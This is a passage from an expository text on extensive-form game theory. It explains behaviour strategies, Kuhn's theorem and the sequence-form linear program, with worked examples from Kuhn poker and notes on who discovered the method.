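| 5 | 63 | 2^11 × 2^5 | 16 × 8 | 23, 11 |
| 7 | 255 | 2^43 × 2^21 | 256 × 128 | 87, 43 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 2^171 × 2^85 | 65,536 × 32,768 | 343, 171 |
| 11 | 4,095 | 2^683 × 2^341 | 2^32 × 2^31 | 1,367, 683 |

At nine moves, the full matrix has 2^256 cells, or about 10^77. Merging duplicate plans reduces this to 2^31, or about two billion, and storing one player's payoffs would then take about 17 gigabytes. Two more moves raise the storage to about 74 exabytes (74 billion gigabytes). When the number of moves is even, one player has more reduced plans than the other. With ten moves, player 1 has 65,536 and player 2 has 2^31, because player 2 first learns something before the second of their five moves, while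 player 1 learns nothing until just before the third.

### Exponential in *N* or in the square root of *N*

When a game in this family has an odd number of moves, its full matrix has exactly 2^((*N*+1)/4) cells and its reduced matrix has 2^(√(*N*+1) − 1), where *N* is the number of nodes. Going from seven moves to nine makes the tree about four times as large. It also quadruples the exponent for the full matrix, from 64 to 256, and roughly doubles the exponent for the reduced matrix, from 15 to 31.

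How much merging helps varies from game to game.

| Game | Cells in the full matrix | Cells in the reduced matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping game | 2^((*N*−1)/2) | ((*N*+3)/4)^2 |
| One-decision card game | 2^((*N*−1)/3) | 2^((*N*−1)/3) |
| Delayed-information game, *L* odd | 2^((*N*+1)/4) | 2^(√(*N*+1) − 1) |
| *n*-card Kuhn poker | roughly 2^(1.3√*N*) | roughly 2^(1.2√*N*) |

In the stopping game, merging reduces exponential growth to quadratic growth because there are no parallel information sets. In the one-decision card game, merging doesn't change the count. In the delayed-information game, it replaces *N* in the exponent with √*N*. In Kuhn poker, the exponent already contains the square root before merging, and merging only lowers the constant that multiplies it.

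Growth exponential in √*N* eventually overtakes every polynomial, but the reduced normal form can look workable on small examples because this takes a while. In the delayed-information game with 255 nodes, the reduced matrix has 32,768 cells, far fewer than the cube of the number of nodes, which is about 17 million. With 1,023 nodes, the matrix has 2.1 billion cells and the cube is 1.1 billion. With 4,095 nodes, the matrix has 9.2 × 10^18 cells, more than a hundred million times the cube. Von Stengel and colleagues put the practical limit at the game with eight or nine moves, where player 2 moves four times. A later section compares solving times on both sides of that limit.

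## Randomising at each move instead of over whole plans

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to every plan, and most plans differ only in what the player would do with cards they weren't dealt. A player can instead choose each move at random when it is time to make it, after seeing their card and the opponent's move. This is a behaviour strategy, in which the player has a separate probability distribution over moves at each information set and draws from each one independently.

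### How many numbers each kind of strategy needs

In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two choices each. The probabilities at each set add up to 1, so one number is enough to describe each set, and a behaviour strategy is a list of six numbers. A mixed strategy over the player's 64 plans needs 63 numbers, since those probabilities also add up to 1.

| Player | Mixed strategy, full plans | Mixed strategy, reduced plans | Behaviour strategy |
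|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, Kuhn poker | 63 | 26 | 6 |
| Player 2, Kuhn poker | 63 | 63 | 6 |
| Player 2, Kuhn poker with 13 cards | 67,108,863 | 67,108,863 | 26 |
| Player 1, delayed-information game with nine moves | 2^171 − 1 | 65,535 | 171 |

The last column grows with the sum of the choices, so it never exceeds the number of nodes in the tree.

Nash and Shapley used this saving to solve a game by hand in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* (1950). The deck has only high and low cards, and each of the three players has eight information sets with two choices at each. The players have 81, 100 and 256 reduced plans, so specifying mixed strategies for all three takes 80 + 99 + 255 = 434 numbers, while behaviour strategies take 24. Ruling out plans that fold a high card reduces these totals to 67 for mixed strategies and 15 for behaviour strategies.

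### The probability of reaching a leaf

Six numbers can replace 63 because the other 57 have no effect on the game. The reason lies in the player's realization weight for each leaf of the tree, which is the probability that the player makes all of their own choices on the path to that leaf, provided the other moves on the path occur. For a behaviour strategy, the weight is the product of the probabilities of those choices. For a mixed strategy, it is the total probability of the plans that include all of them.

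The probability that play ends at the leaf is then a product of three factors:

probability of the leaf = (player 1's weight) × (player 2's weight) × (probability of the chance moves on the path)

The formula holds because the players draw their plans independently of each other and of chance. Suppose player 1 draws plan *i* with probability *pᵢ* and player 2 draws plan *j* with probability *qⱼ*. If chance makes the moves on the path, play reaches the leaf exactly when each plan includes its player's choices on that path. Summing *pᵢqⱼ* over all such pairs gives the sum of the *pᵢ* times the sum of the *qⱼ*, and these two sums are the players' weights.

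For example, take the leaf where player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack, and player 1 checks, faces a bluff and calls. In the equilibrium where player 1 first checks with every card, both players' weights are 1/3. The deal has probability 1/6, so play ends at this leaf with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/54.

A player's expected payoff is the sum over all leaves of the payoff times this probability. A mixed strategy therefore affects the payoffs only through its weights, so two mixed strategies with the same weights do equally well against every opponent. Kuhn called such strategies realization equivalent. As *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes, duplicate plans are the simplest case, since full plans with the same reduced form have the same weight at every leaf.

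Mixtures of quite different plans can also be equivalent. In the equilibrium strategy described earlier, player 2 mixes three plans equally: a passive one, one that bluffs with the jack, and one that calls with the queen. Kuhn found another optimal mixture, which uses the passive plan two-thirds of the time and otherwise a plan that both bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen. Under either mixture, player 2 bluffs with a third of the jacks and calls with a third of the queens. Player 2 never holds both cards in one hand, so whether the same plan does both never affects play.

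### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy is realization equivalent to some behaviour strategy, meaning that both reach each node with the same probability. In Foo and Schipper's (2025) statement of the result, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has such a behaviour strategy.

The proof builds the behaviour strategy from the weights. With perfect recall, all nodes in any one of the player's information sets follow the same sequence of the player's own choices, called the set's parent sequence. Here *x*(*s*) is the weight of a sequence *s*, and *sc* is *s* followed by choice *c*. The empty sequence has weight 1.

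Every plan that includes all the choices in the parent sequence *s* also makes exactly one choice at the information set. Sorting these plans by that choice splits their total probability:

*x*(*s*) = sum of *x*(*sc*) over the choices *c* at the set

The behaviour strategy plays each choice with the probability

*b*(*c*) = *x*(*sc*) / *x*(*s*)

These probabilities add up to 1 because of the previous equation. If *x*(*s*) is 0, the player never reaches this information set, so any probabilities work. Von Stengel suggests making all the choices there equally likely.

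Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence recovers the original weight. For a sequence of three choices,

*b*(*c*₁) × *b*(*c*₂) × *b*(*c*₃) = *x*(*c*₁)/1 × *x*(*c*₁*c*₂)/*x*(*c*₁) × *x*(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃)/*x*(*c*₁*c*₂) = *x*(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃)

Each intermediate weight appears in one numerator and one denominator, so it cancels. If the weight drops to 0 partway along the sequence, the choice where it drops has probability 0, so the product is 0, which is also the weight of the whole sequence. The behaviour strategy therefore gives every leaf the same weight as the mixed strategy does.

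The argument works only if each information set has a single parent sequence. If a player could forget an earlier choice, the nodes in one set might follow different sequences, and the division could give a different answer for each. A later section covers this case. For players who do remember, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) extend the theorem from finite games to games where a player can choose from a continuous range, such as any bet size between two limits.

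Converting a behaviour strategy to a mixed one is simpler, because the player gives each plan the product of the probabilities of its choices. Player 2's equilibrium behaviour strategy, with its two probabilities of 1/3, becomes a mixture of four plans: 4/9 on the passive plan, 2/9 on the plan that only bluffs, 2/9 on the plan that only calls, and 1/9 on the plan that does both. This is another mixture with the same weights as Kuhn's two.

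A solver therefore needs to search only behaviour strategies. Every mixed strategy a player could switch to has an equivalent behaviour strategy, so if neither player can gain by switching to another behaviour strategy, the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the full matrix.

### Converting a mixture from Kuhn poker

One of the optimal mixtures that Kuhn lists for player 1 uses three plans.

| Plan with J | Plan with Q | Plan with K | Probability |
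|---|---|---|---|
| check, then fold | check, then fold | check, then call | 5/9 |
| check, then fold | check, then call | bet | 1/3 |
| bet | check, then call | check, then call | 1/9 |

The weight of a sequence is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that include it. For example, the player checks the king and then calls a bet in the first and third plans, so that sequence has weight 5/9 + 1/9 = 2/3.

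| Card | Bet | Check | Check, then fold | Check, then call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| K | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The opening probabilities are the weights in the table, because the parent sequence is empty and has weight 1. Player 1 bets the jack one time in nine and the king one time in three, and never bets the queen. The probability of each reply to a bet is the weight of its sequence divided by the weight of the parent sequence. With the queen, player 1 calls with probability (4/9)/1 = 4/9. With the king, the probability is (2/3)/(2/3) = 1. Using the weight of 2/3 as the probability of calling would wrongly make player 1 fold a third of the kings that face a bet. With the jack, player 1 always folds, since (8/9)/(8/9) = 1.

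The result is the member of the equilibrium family from the first section with γ = 1/3. The conversion removes the correlation between bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen. In the mixture, the plan that bluffs with the jack also calls with the queen, so both choices occur together in 1/9 of the draws. The behaviour strategy makes the choices independently, so they would occur together with probability 1/9 × 4/9 = 4/81. The payoffs do not change because no hand involves both choices.

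Kuhn lists twelve basic mixtures for player 1, and every optimal mixture is a weighted average of them. The optimal mixtures form a five-dimensional set, but converting them to behaviour strategies leaves a family with a single parameter, γ. Four of the twelve basic mixtures become the same behaviour strategy, with γ = 1/2.

### Why this does not give a linear program

Behaviour strategies are short and as general as mixed strategies over whole plans, but their probabilities cannot replace the plan probabilities in the linear program. The expected payoff multiplies a player's own move probabilities together, and a linear program can multiply an unknown only by a known number.

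Suppose player 1 has the jack and player 2 has the king, which player 2 always bets or calls with. Player 1 checks with probability *p* and folds to a bet with probability *f*. Player 1 loses 1 by checking and then folding, and 2 otherwise, so the expected payoff is

−1 × *pf* − 2 × (1 − *pf*) = −2 + *pf*

Player 1's problem is not a linear program because it multiplies two unknowns, *p* and *f*. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, gives an example from Kuhn poker in which player 1 checks with probability 0.1, player 2 bets with probability 0.4, and player 1 folds with probability 0.8. Play reaches that leaf with probability 1/6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, where 0.1 and 0.8 are both player 1's choices.

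The products get longer as a player makes more moves. In the delayed-information game with nine moves, the probability of reaching each leaf is the product of five of player 1's probabilities and four of player 2's. Nash and Shapley found terms with up to five factors in their poker game and did not write out the payoff functions because they considered it too tedious.

A game with one player and two moves shows the problem. The player can stop at once and earn 1, or continue. After continuing, the player can stop and earn 0, or continue again and earn 4. If the player continues with probability *p* at the first move and *q* at the second, the expected payoff is 1 − *p* + 4*pq*.

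| Behaviour strategy | *p* | *q* | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always continue | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| always stop | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| average of these two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| continue, then stop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stop, but continue if at the second move | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| average of these two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The payoff is not linear, so averaging two strategies does not always average their payoffs. The average of "always continue" and "always stop" earns 1.5, which is less than the 2.5 average of their payoffs. The average of the other pair also earns 1.5, which is more than the 0.5 average of their payoffs.

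This also makes it harder to find the best strategy by gradual improvement. At "always stop", the payoff is 1. Raising *p* slightly lowers it unless *q* is at least 1/4, and raising *q* alone changes nothing, so no small change helps, although continuing twice would earn 4. Backward induction solves this game at once, but it can't be used in a game with hidden cards. Nash and Shapley ran into the same difficulty with their equilibrium conditions, which test one probability at a time. They point out that a strategy could pass every test even though the player could still gain by changing two or more probabilities together.

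The payoff contains products of a player's own probabilities only when that player can move more than once on the same path. In Kuhn poker, player 2 has six information sets, but each hand passes through only one of them, so for any fixed strategy of player 1 the payoff is linear in player 2's six probabilities. Player 1 can move twice in a hand, so the payoff includes products of player 1's probabilities at successive information sets.

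In the two-move game, a player can earn 2.5, the average of 4 and 1, by tossing a coin at the start to choose between always continuing and always stopping. Continuing once and continuing twice both have weight 1/2, so Kuhn's division gives *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1. Averaging the two strategies' move probabilities would wrongly give *q* = 1/2. Their weights do average correctly, and the payoff is linear in the weights, since it equals the weight of stopping at once plus 4 times the weight of continuing twice. The next section therefore uses the weights as the unknowns.

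## The sequence form: a linear program the size of the tree

The sequence form describes a game by the players' sequences instead of their plans. A player's strategy becomes a realization plan, a list of one realization weight for each of that player's sequences. Von Stengel (1996) named it in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposing it as a description similar to the normal form but with linear instead of exponential size.

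In Kuhn poker each player has 13 sequences, so a realization plan has 13 weights. A sequence's name gives the card (J, Q or K) followed by the player's actions: k for check, b for bet, f for fold and c for call. With the jack, player 1 has the sequences Jk, Jb, Jkf and Jkc, where Jkc means checking and then calling a bet. Player 2 moves only once in a hand, and with the jack has Jk and Jb in reply to a check, and Jf and Jc in reply to a bet. The empty sequence is ∅.

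### The constraints on a realization plan

The weights *x* of player 1 cannot be negative, and they must satisfy the equations from the previous section:

*x*(∅) = 1

sum of *x*(*sc*) over the choices *c* at the set = *x*(*s*), for every information set with parent sequence *s*

In Kuhn poker, the equations for the jack are *x*(Jk) + *x*(Jb) = *x*(∅) for the opening move and *x*(Jkf) + *x*(Jkc) = *x*(Jk) for the reply to a bet. The queen and the king have two similar equations each, and *x*(∅) = 1 brings the total to seven. Player 2's weights *y* also satisfy seven equations. Six of them have *y*(∅) on the right, because player 2 has made no earlier choice at any information set.

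In matrix notation, player 1's equations are *Ex* = *e*, where *E* has a row for each equation and a column for each sequence. The row for an information set has a 1 under each sequence that ends with a choice at that set, a −1 under the parent sequence, and zeros elsewhere. The vector *e* is a 1 followed by zeros. Player 2's equations, *Fy* = *f*, are built in the same way.

### Every solution of the constraints is a strategy

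The weights of any mixed strategy satisfy these equations, but a linear program also needs the converse, that every solution to the equations gives the weights of some strategy. Otherwise, a solver could return a solution that doesn't correspond to any playable strategy.

The division behind Kuhn's theorem relies only on these equations, so it turns any non-negative numbers *x* that satisfy them into a behaviour strategy, giving choice *c* the probability *x*(*sc*)/*x*(*s*). Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence gives back the numbers *x*. If *x*(*s*) is 0, the numbers for all sequences that extend *s* are 0 too, since non-negative numbers that add up to 0 must all be 0. The behaviour strategy therefore has exactly the weights *x*, and so does the equivalent mixed strategy.

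The constraints also describe a geometric shape. In Kuhn poker, player 2 chooses one probability at each of six information sets, so the realization plans form a six-dimensional cube. The cube has 64 corners, one for each of player 2's plans, but only 12 faces. Player 1's realization plans form a product of three triangles, one per card, because the weights of betting, check-folding and check-calling with a given card add up to 1. That shape has 27 corners and nine faces. Von Stengel shows that the corners are always the reduced plans, and that the number of faces is at most linear in the size of the tree. With a 52-card deck, player 2's cube has about 2 × 10^31 corners and 208 faces. The linear program is small because it describes this shape by its faces, whereas a mixed strategy needs a probability for every corner.

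### The payoff matrix

The payoff matrix *A* has a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2. Every leaf of the tree determines one sequence for each player, and it contributes its payoff, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the path, to the cell for that pair. All other cells are 0. The expected payoff is then

sum of *x*(*s*) × *A*(*s*, *t*) × *y*(*t*) over all pairs of sequences *s* and *t*

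which is *x*ᵀ*Ay* in matrix notation. This is the formula for the probability of a leaf from the previous section, added up over the leaves.

Several leaves share a cell if only chance moves distinguish them. In the one-decision game with 50 cards, if the card stays face down, the player has two non-empty sequences, one per action, and the cell for each adds up the contributions of 50 leaves. A leaf where one player has not yet moved goes in the row or column of that player's empty sequence. In the small example from von Stengel's lecture, player 2 can end the game with the first move, and the resulting payoff of 5 goes in the row of player 1's empty sequence. The sequence form of that game has 7 × 9 = 63 cells, of which 12 are non-zero, one for each leaf. The full matrix has 128 cells but the reduced matrix has only 36, so in a game this small the reduced matrix can be more compact than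 the sequence form.

The sequence-form matrix of Kuhn poker has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, of which 30 are non-zero. The table below leaves out the row and column of the empty sequence, which contain only zeros, and shows the payoffs before they are multiplied by 1/6, the probability of each deal.

| | Jk | Jb | Qk | Qb | Kk | Kb | Jf | Jc | Qf | Qc | Kf | Kc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
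| Jk | | | −1 | | −1 | | | | | | | |
| Jb | | | | | | | | | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Jkf | | | | −1 | | −1 | | | | | | |
| Jkc | | | | −2 | | −2 | | | | | | |
| Qk | 1 | | | | −1 | | | | | | | |
| Qb | | | | | | | 1 | 2 | | | 1 | −2 |
| Qkf | | −1 | | | | −1 | | | | | | |
| Qkc | | 2 | | | | −2 | | | | | | |
| Kk | 1 | | 1 | | | | | | | | | |
| Kb | | | | | | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Kkf | | −1 | | −1 | | | | | | | | |
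| Kkc | | 2 | | 2 | | | | | | | | |

For example, the −2 in row Qkc and column Kb is the payoff at the leaf where player 1 checks with the queen and then calls when player 2 bets with the king. Row Qk contains only the leaves where player 2 also checks, because if player 2 bets, player 1 has to move again and the sequence gets longer.

### The best response as a linear program

Suppose player 2's realization plan *y* is fixed. Let *a*(*s*) be the sum of *A*(*s*, *t*) × *y*(*t*) over player 2's sequences *t*. This is what player 1 collects at the leaves that end sequence *s*, provided player 1 plays *s*. In matrix notation, *a* is the vector *Ay*. Player 1's best response solves the following problem:

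maximise the sum of *a*(*s*)*x*(*s*), subject to *Ex* = *e* and *x* ≥ 0

The dual program has one unknown for each equation, so it has a number *p*₀ for the empty sequence and a number *p*(*h*) for each of player 1's information sets *h*. It has one inequality for each sequence. If *s* ends with a choice at the set *h*, the inequality is

*p*(*h*) ≥ *a*(*s*) + sum of *p*(*h*′) over the information sets *h*′ that directly follow *s*

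For the empty sequence, *p*₀ replaces *p*(*h*). Together these inequalities are *E*ᵀ*p* ≥ *Ay*, and the dual program minimizes *p*₀ subject to them.

For any numbers that satisfy the inequalities, *p*₀ is an upper bound on player 1's expected payoff from any realization plan *x*. We can show this by multiplying the inequality for each sequence *s* by *x*(*s*) and adding the results. On the right, the terms *a*(*s*)*x*(*s*) add up to the expected payoff. Each *p*(*h*) appears on the left with the total weight of the sequences that end at *h*, and on the right with the weight of the parent sequence of *h*. The constraints on *x* make these weights equal, so *p*(*h*) cancels and only *p*₀ remains on the left.

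The bound is also attainable. Starting with the information sets that have no later ones below them and working up to *p*₀, we set each *p*(*h*) to the largest right-hand side among its choices. If player 1 always makes a choice with the largest value, the inequalities for the sequences played all hold with equality, and the payoff is exactly *p*₀. The smallest possible *p*₀ is therefore the payoff of a best response.

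This procedure is backward induction. It fails for the whole game but works here because a fixed *y* determines how likely each node in an information set is. For example, suppose player 2 plays the Kuhn poker equilibrium strategy but never bluffs with the jack. The entries below are the right-hand sides of the inequalities.

| Player 1's card | Fold to a bet | Call a bet | Larger of the two | Open by checking | Open by betting | Larger of the two |
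|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Q | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

The value of checking is the payoff when player 2 also checks plus the value of the reply to a bet. The last column adds up to *p*₀ = 1/18, which is player 1's profit from the first section against an opponent who never bluffs.

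### Letting the opponent choose as well

Player 2 wants the realization plan *y* that makes player 1's best response worth as little as possible. In player 1's maximisation problem, an unknown *y* would produce products *x*(*s*)*y*(*t*) of two unknowns, and the problem would no longer be linear. The dual program does not contain *x* at all. It contains *y* only in the numbers *a*(*s*), where known payoffs multiply it. Player 2 can therefore treat *p* and *y* as unknowns together and solve one linear program:

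minimise *p*₀, subject to *E*ᵀ*p* ≥ *Ay*, *Fy* = *f* and *y* ≥ 0

Textbooks usually write the objective as *e*ᵀ*p*, which is the same as *p*₀ because *e* has a single 1 in the first position.

The same steps with the roles exchanged give player 1's program. It has a number *q*₀ for player 2's empty sequence and one number for each of player 2's information sets:

maximise *q*₀, subject to *F*ᵀ*q* ≤ *A*ᵀ*x*, *Ex* = *e* and *x* ≥ 0

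For any *x*, *y*, *p* and *q* that satisfy the constraints, the bound from the previous subsection and its mirror image give

*q*₀ ≤ *x*ᵀ*Ay* ≤ *p*₀

The two programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal. At the optimum, player 1 cannot get more than *x*ᵀ*Ay* against *y*, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 to less against *x*, so the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, in any equilibrium each plan is a best response to the other, so the smallest *p*₀ for that *y* and the largest *q*₀ for that *x* both equal the payoff, and both plans are optimal. The program in the second section, which has one row per plan, is the special case where *E* and *F* each consist of a single row of ones.

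### Kuhn poker in full

Player 2's program for Kuhn poker has 20 variables, made up of 13 weights *y* and seven numbers *p*. It has 13 inequalities, one for each of player 1's sequences, and seven equations. The seven numbers are *p*₀, *p*(J), *p*(Q) and *p*(K) for the opening moves, and *r*(J), *r*(Q) and *r*(K) for the replies to a bet after checking. In the table, each weight appears without the *y*, so Qk stands for *y*(Qk). The last two columns give both sides of each inequality at the solution.

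| Player 1's sequence | Inequality | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | *p*₀ − *p*(J) − *p*(Q) − *p*(K) ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jk | *p*(J) − *r*(J) ≥ −(Qk + Kk)/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Jb | *p*(J) ≥ (Qf + Kf − 2Qc − 2Kc)/6 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Jkf | *r*(J) ≥ −(Qb + Kb)/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Jkc | *r*(J) ≥ −(Qb + Kb)/3 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Qk | *p*(Q) − *r*(Q) ≥ (Jk − Kk)/6 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Qb | *p*(Q) ≥ (Jf + Kf + 2Jc − 2Kc)/6 | −1/9 | −1/6 |
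| Qkf | *r*(Q) ≥ −(Jb + Kb)/6 | −2/9 | −2/9 |
| Qkc | *r*(Q) ≥ (Jb − Kb)/3 | −2/9 | −2/9 |
| Kk | *p*(K) − *r*(K) ≥ (Jk + Qk)/6 | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| Kb | *p*(K) ≥ (Jf + Qf + 2Jc + 2Qc)/6 | 7/18 | 7/18 |
| Kkf | *r*(K) ≥ −(Jb + Qb)/6 | 1/9 | −1/18 |
| Kkc | *r*(K) ≥ (Jb + Qb)/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

A solver handles this program in its full form, but a little poker makes it small enough to solve by hand. Player 2 loses nothing by always betting or calling with the king, always folding the jack to a bet, and never betting the queen. Two weights remain open, the probability *β* of bluffing with the jack after a check and the probability *α* of calling a bet with the queen. Taking the largest right-hand side at each information set, as in the best-response calculation, gives

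*p*(J) = the larger of −1/3 and −(1 + 3*α*)/6

*p*(Q) = the larger of −*β*/3 and −(1 − *β*)/6

*p*(K) = (2 + the larger of *α* and *β*)/6

and *p*₀ is the sum of the three. More calls with the queen make it less profitable for player 1 to bluff with the jack, so *p*(J) falls until *α* reaches 1/3 and then stays at −1/3. The value of the queen falls until *β* reaches 1/3, where calling and folding become equally good for player 1, and then rises. The value of the king rises with *α* or *β*, whichever is larger, because player 1's king wins more from bluffs and loose calls. Below 1/3, raising either probability lowers the jack's or the queen's value faster than it raises the king's. Above 1/3, nothing falls any further. The minimum is at *α* = *β* = 1/3.

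This is player 2's equilibrium strategy from the first section. It gives player 1 these values:

| Player 1's card | Value at the opening move | Value when facing a bet after checking |
|---|---|---|
| J | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Q | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| K | 7/18 | 1/9 |

The opening values add up to −6/18 − 2/18 + 7/18 = −1/18, so player 2 can hold player 1 to −1/18.

Player 1's program confirms that no plan of player 2 does better. If player 1 uses the equilibrium strategy that opens by checking every card, player 2's information sets after a check have values 1/3 with the jack, 0 with the queen and −7/18 with the king, measured as payoffs to player 1. The three sets after a bet have value 0 because player 1 never bets. The six values add up to *q*₀ = −1/18, which equals *p*₀.

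Three of the 13 inequalities are strict at the solution, those for the sequences Jkc, Qb and Kkf. Choosing any of these sequences would earn player 1 less than the best alternative, so every equilibrium strategy of player 1 gives them weight 0. In equilibrium, player 1 therefore never calls with the jack, opens with a bet on the queen, or folds the king. The other ten inequalities hold with equality, which allows player 1 the range of equilibrium strategies described by the parameter *γ*.

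### What the numbers *p* mean

The number *p*(*h*) is player 1's expected payoff from information set *h* onwards, multiplied by the probability that the opponent and chance make the moves that lead there. That probability leaves out player 1's own choices. Dividing *p*(*h*) by that probability gives the ordinary expected payoff.

| Information set | *p* | Probability from the opponent and chance | Expected payoff from there |
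|---|---|---|---|
| opening with J | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| opening with Q | −1/9 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| opening with K | 7/18 | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| J facing a bet | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1 |
| Q facing a bet | −2/9 | 2/9 | −1 |
| K facing a bet | 1/9 | 1/18 | 2 |

With the king, for example, player 1 faces a bet only if player 2 has the jack and bluffs, which has probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, and calling then wins 2. Because each value is already multiplied by its probability, the inequalities can add up the values of several later information sets without further weights.

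Ferrando and Kohn (2026), in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, derive this interpretation from the duality of the two programs. They model a plate appearance, in which a batter decides whether to swing without knowing the pitch, and solve a shortened version with the sequence form. They point out that the product of probability and payoff is the counterfactual value, which people who solve large poker games by repeated improvement had defined separately.

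Ferrando and Kohn state the result for every information set that the opponent and chance reach with positive probability, which is slightly too broad. Suppose a player can stop and earn 5, or continue and then choose between 1 and 2. The inequalities require the first decision's value to be at least 5 and at least the second's, and the second's to be at least 2. A solver that minimises the first value gets 5, but it may return any number between 2 and 5 for the second, whose true value is 2. The values are certain to be right only at information sets that some best response reaches. In Kuhn poker they are all right, because each of player 1's six sets is reached by some best response to player 2's plan. Where the solver could return a wrong value, recomputing the values from the last decisions upwards, with *y* fixed, gives the correct ones.

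### From the solution back to moves

A solver returns weights, and dividing each weight by that of its parent sequence, as in the proof, gives the probability of the move. For player 2 in Kuhn poker, every parent sequence is empty and has weight 1, so the weights are already the move probabilities.

Player 1's program has many solutions, and a solver that moves from corner to corner, such as the simplex method, returns one of the two ends of the family, *γ* = 0 or *γ* = 1. The *γ* = 1 solution contains a case that did not come up when converting Kuhn's mixture earlier.

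| Card | Bet | Check | Check, then fold | Check, then call | Probability of calling a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

With the king, player 1 always bets, so the weight of checking is 0 and the division is 0/0. The solution therefore doesn't specify how player 1 should respond to a bet after checking a king. This doesn't matter for a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 never gets there. But if someone assigns equal probabilities there, a player 1 who checks a king by mistake will fold to a bet half the time. Realization plans leave out exactly the choices that merging duplicate plans removes.

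### Why the solution is exact

If all payoffs and chance probabilities are rational, the linear program has a rational solution whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the tree. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the region that the constraints define. At a corner, as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns, so the corner is the solution of a square system of linear equations. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a ratio of two determinants. Clearing denominators makes the entries integers, and a determinant with *k* rows and integer entries of size at most *M* is no larger than *k*! × *M*^*k*, so for fixed *M* its number of digits grows only slightly faster than *k*.

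If payoffs in Kuhn poker are measured in sixths of a unit, all the coefficients are integers between −2 and 2. With 20 unknowns, the bound allows numerators and denominators of up to 25 digits, but the solution needs no denominator above 18.

A polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs can therefore return the probability 1/3 exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Solvers that use rounded decimals are faster but return an approximate equilibrium. Von Stengel and colleagues used exact integers throughout their pivoting algorithm, which works on the sequence form and also solves games that are not zero-sum. Pivoting methods such as theirs and the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed inputs, so the polynomial-time guarantee comes from other linear programming algorithms.

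### Why the explosion is gone

Player 2's program has at most 2*N* + 1 non-zero coefficients for a tree with *N* nodes. The matrix *A* has at most one non-zero entry per leaf. *E* and *F* together have two entries for the empty sequences, one −1 for each information set, and one 1 for each choice. Each information set contains at least one decision node, so there are at most *N* information sets and leaves combined. Each choice labels at least one of the tree's *N* − 1 edges, so there are at most *N* − 1 choices. In Kuhn poker, which has 55 nodes, the program has 30 + 19 + 19 = 68 non-zero coefficients.

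With a deck of 52 cards, the program has 314 variables, 209 inequalities, 105 equations and 13,886 non-zero coefficients, compared with about 1.3 × 10^56 cells in the reduced matrix. The full sequence-form matrix has 209 × 209 cells, but most are zero, and a solver can skip storing the zeros.

Parallel information sets, which share the same parent sequence, multiply the number of plans in the normal form. The sequence form gives each set its own equation and weights, so the number of weights only adds. It still gives the exact expected payoff because no path through the tree passes through two parallel sets. If a path did, the player's choice at the first set would be part of the sequence leading to the second, and their parent sequences would differ. Each payoff therefore depends on the choice at no more than one of the parallel sets, and the expected payoff is a sum of separate terms.

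The effect is clearest in the one-decision game, where 50 visible cards give the player 2^50 plans but only 101 sequences. The opponent has only the empty sequence, with weight 1, so *y* is fixed. The remaining unknowns are one number for each card, which must be at least 1/50 of the payoff of either action, and a total, which must be at least the sum of these numbers. Minimising the total picks the larger payoff for each card, using the same 50 comparisons that solve the game by hand.

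### Who discovered the method

Romanovsky (1962) was the first to publish the idea, in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, a three-page note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. "Complete memory" means perfect recall. Romanovsky (also spelled Romanovskii) turned a game tree into a matrix game in which linear constraints restrict the players' strategies. Abraham Charnes had shown in 1953 how to solve such constrained games in the zero-sum case. According to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked the note until the 1990s.

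Several researchers arrived at the idea of using sequences independently. In 1988, Reinhard Selten defined strategies and payoffs in terms of sequences to make the payoffs linear, but he did not use them for computation. Daphne Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm for zero-sum games with perfect recall that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. It uses sequences for one player but still relies on full plans for the other, and a later section explains how it avoids listing those plans. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel presented the linear program with sequences for both players in 1994, and von Stengel set out the sequence form as a general description of games with perfect recall in 1996.

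## The two methods compared on the same games

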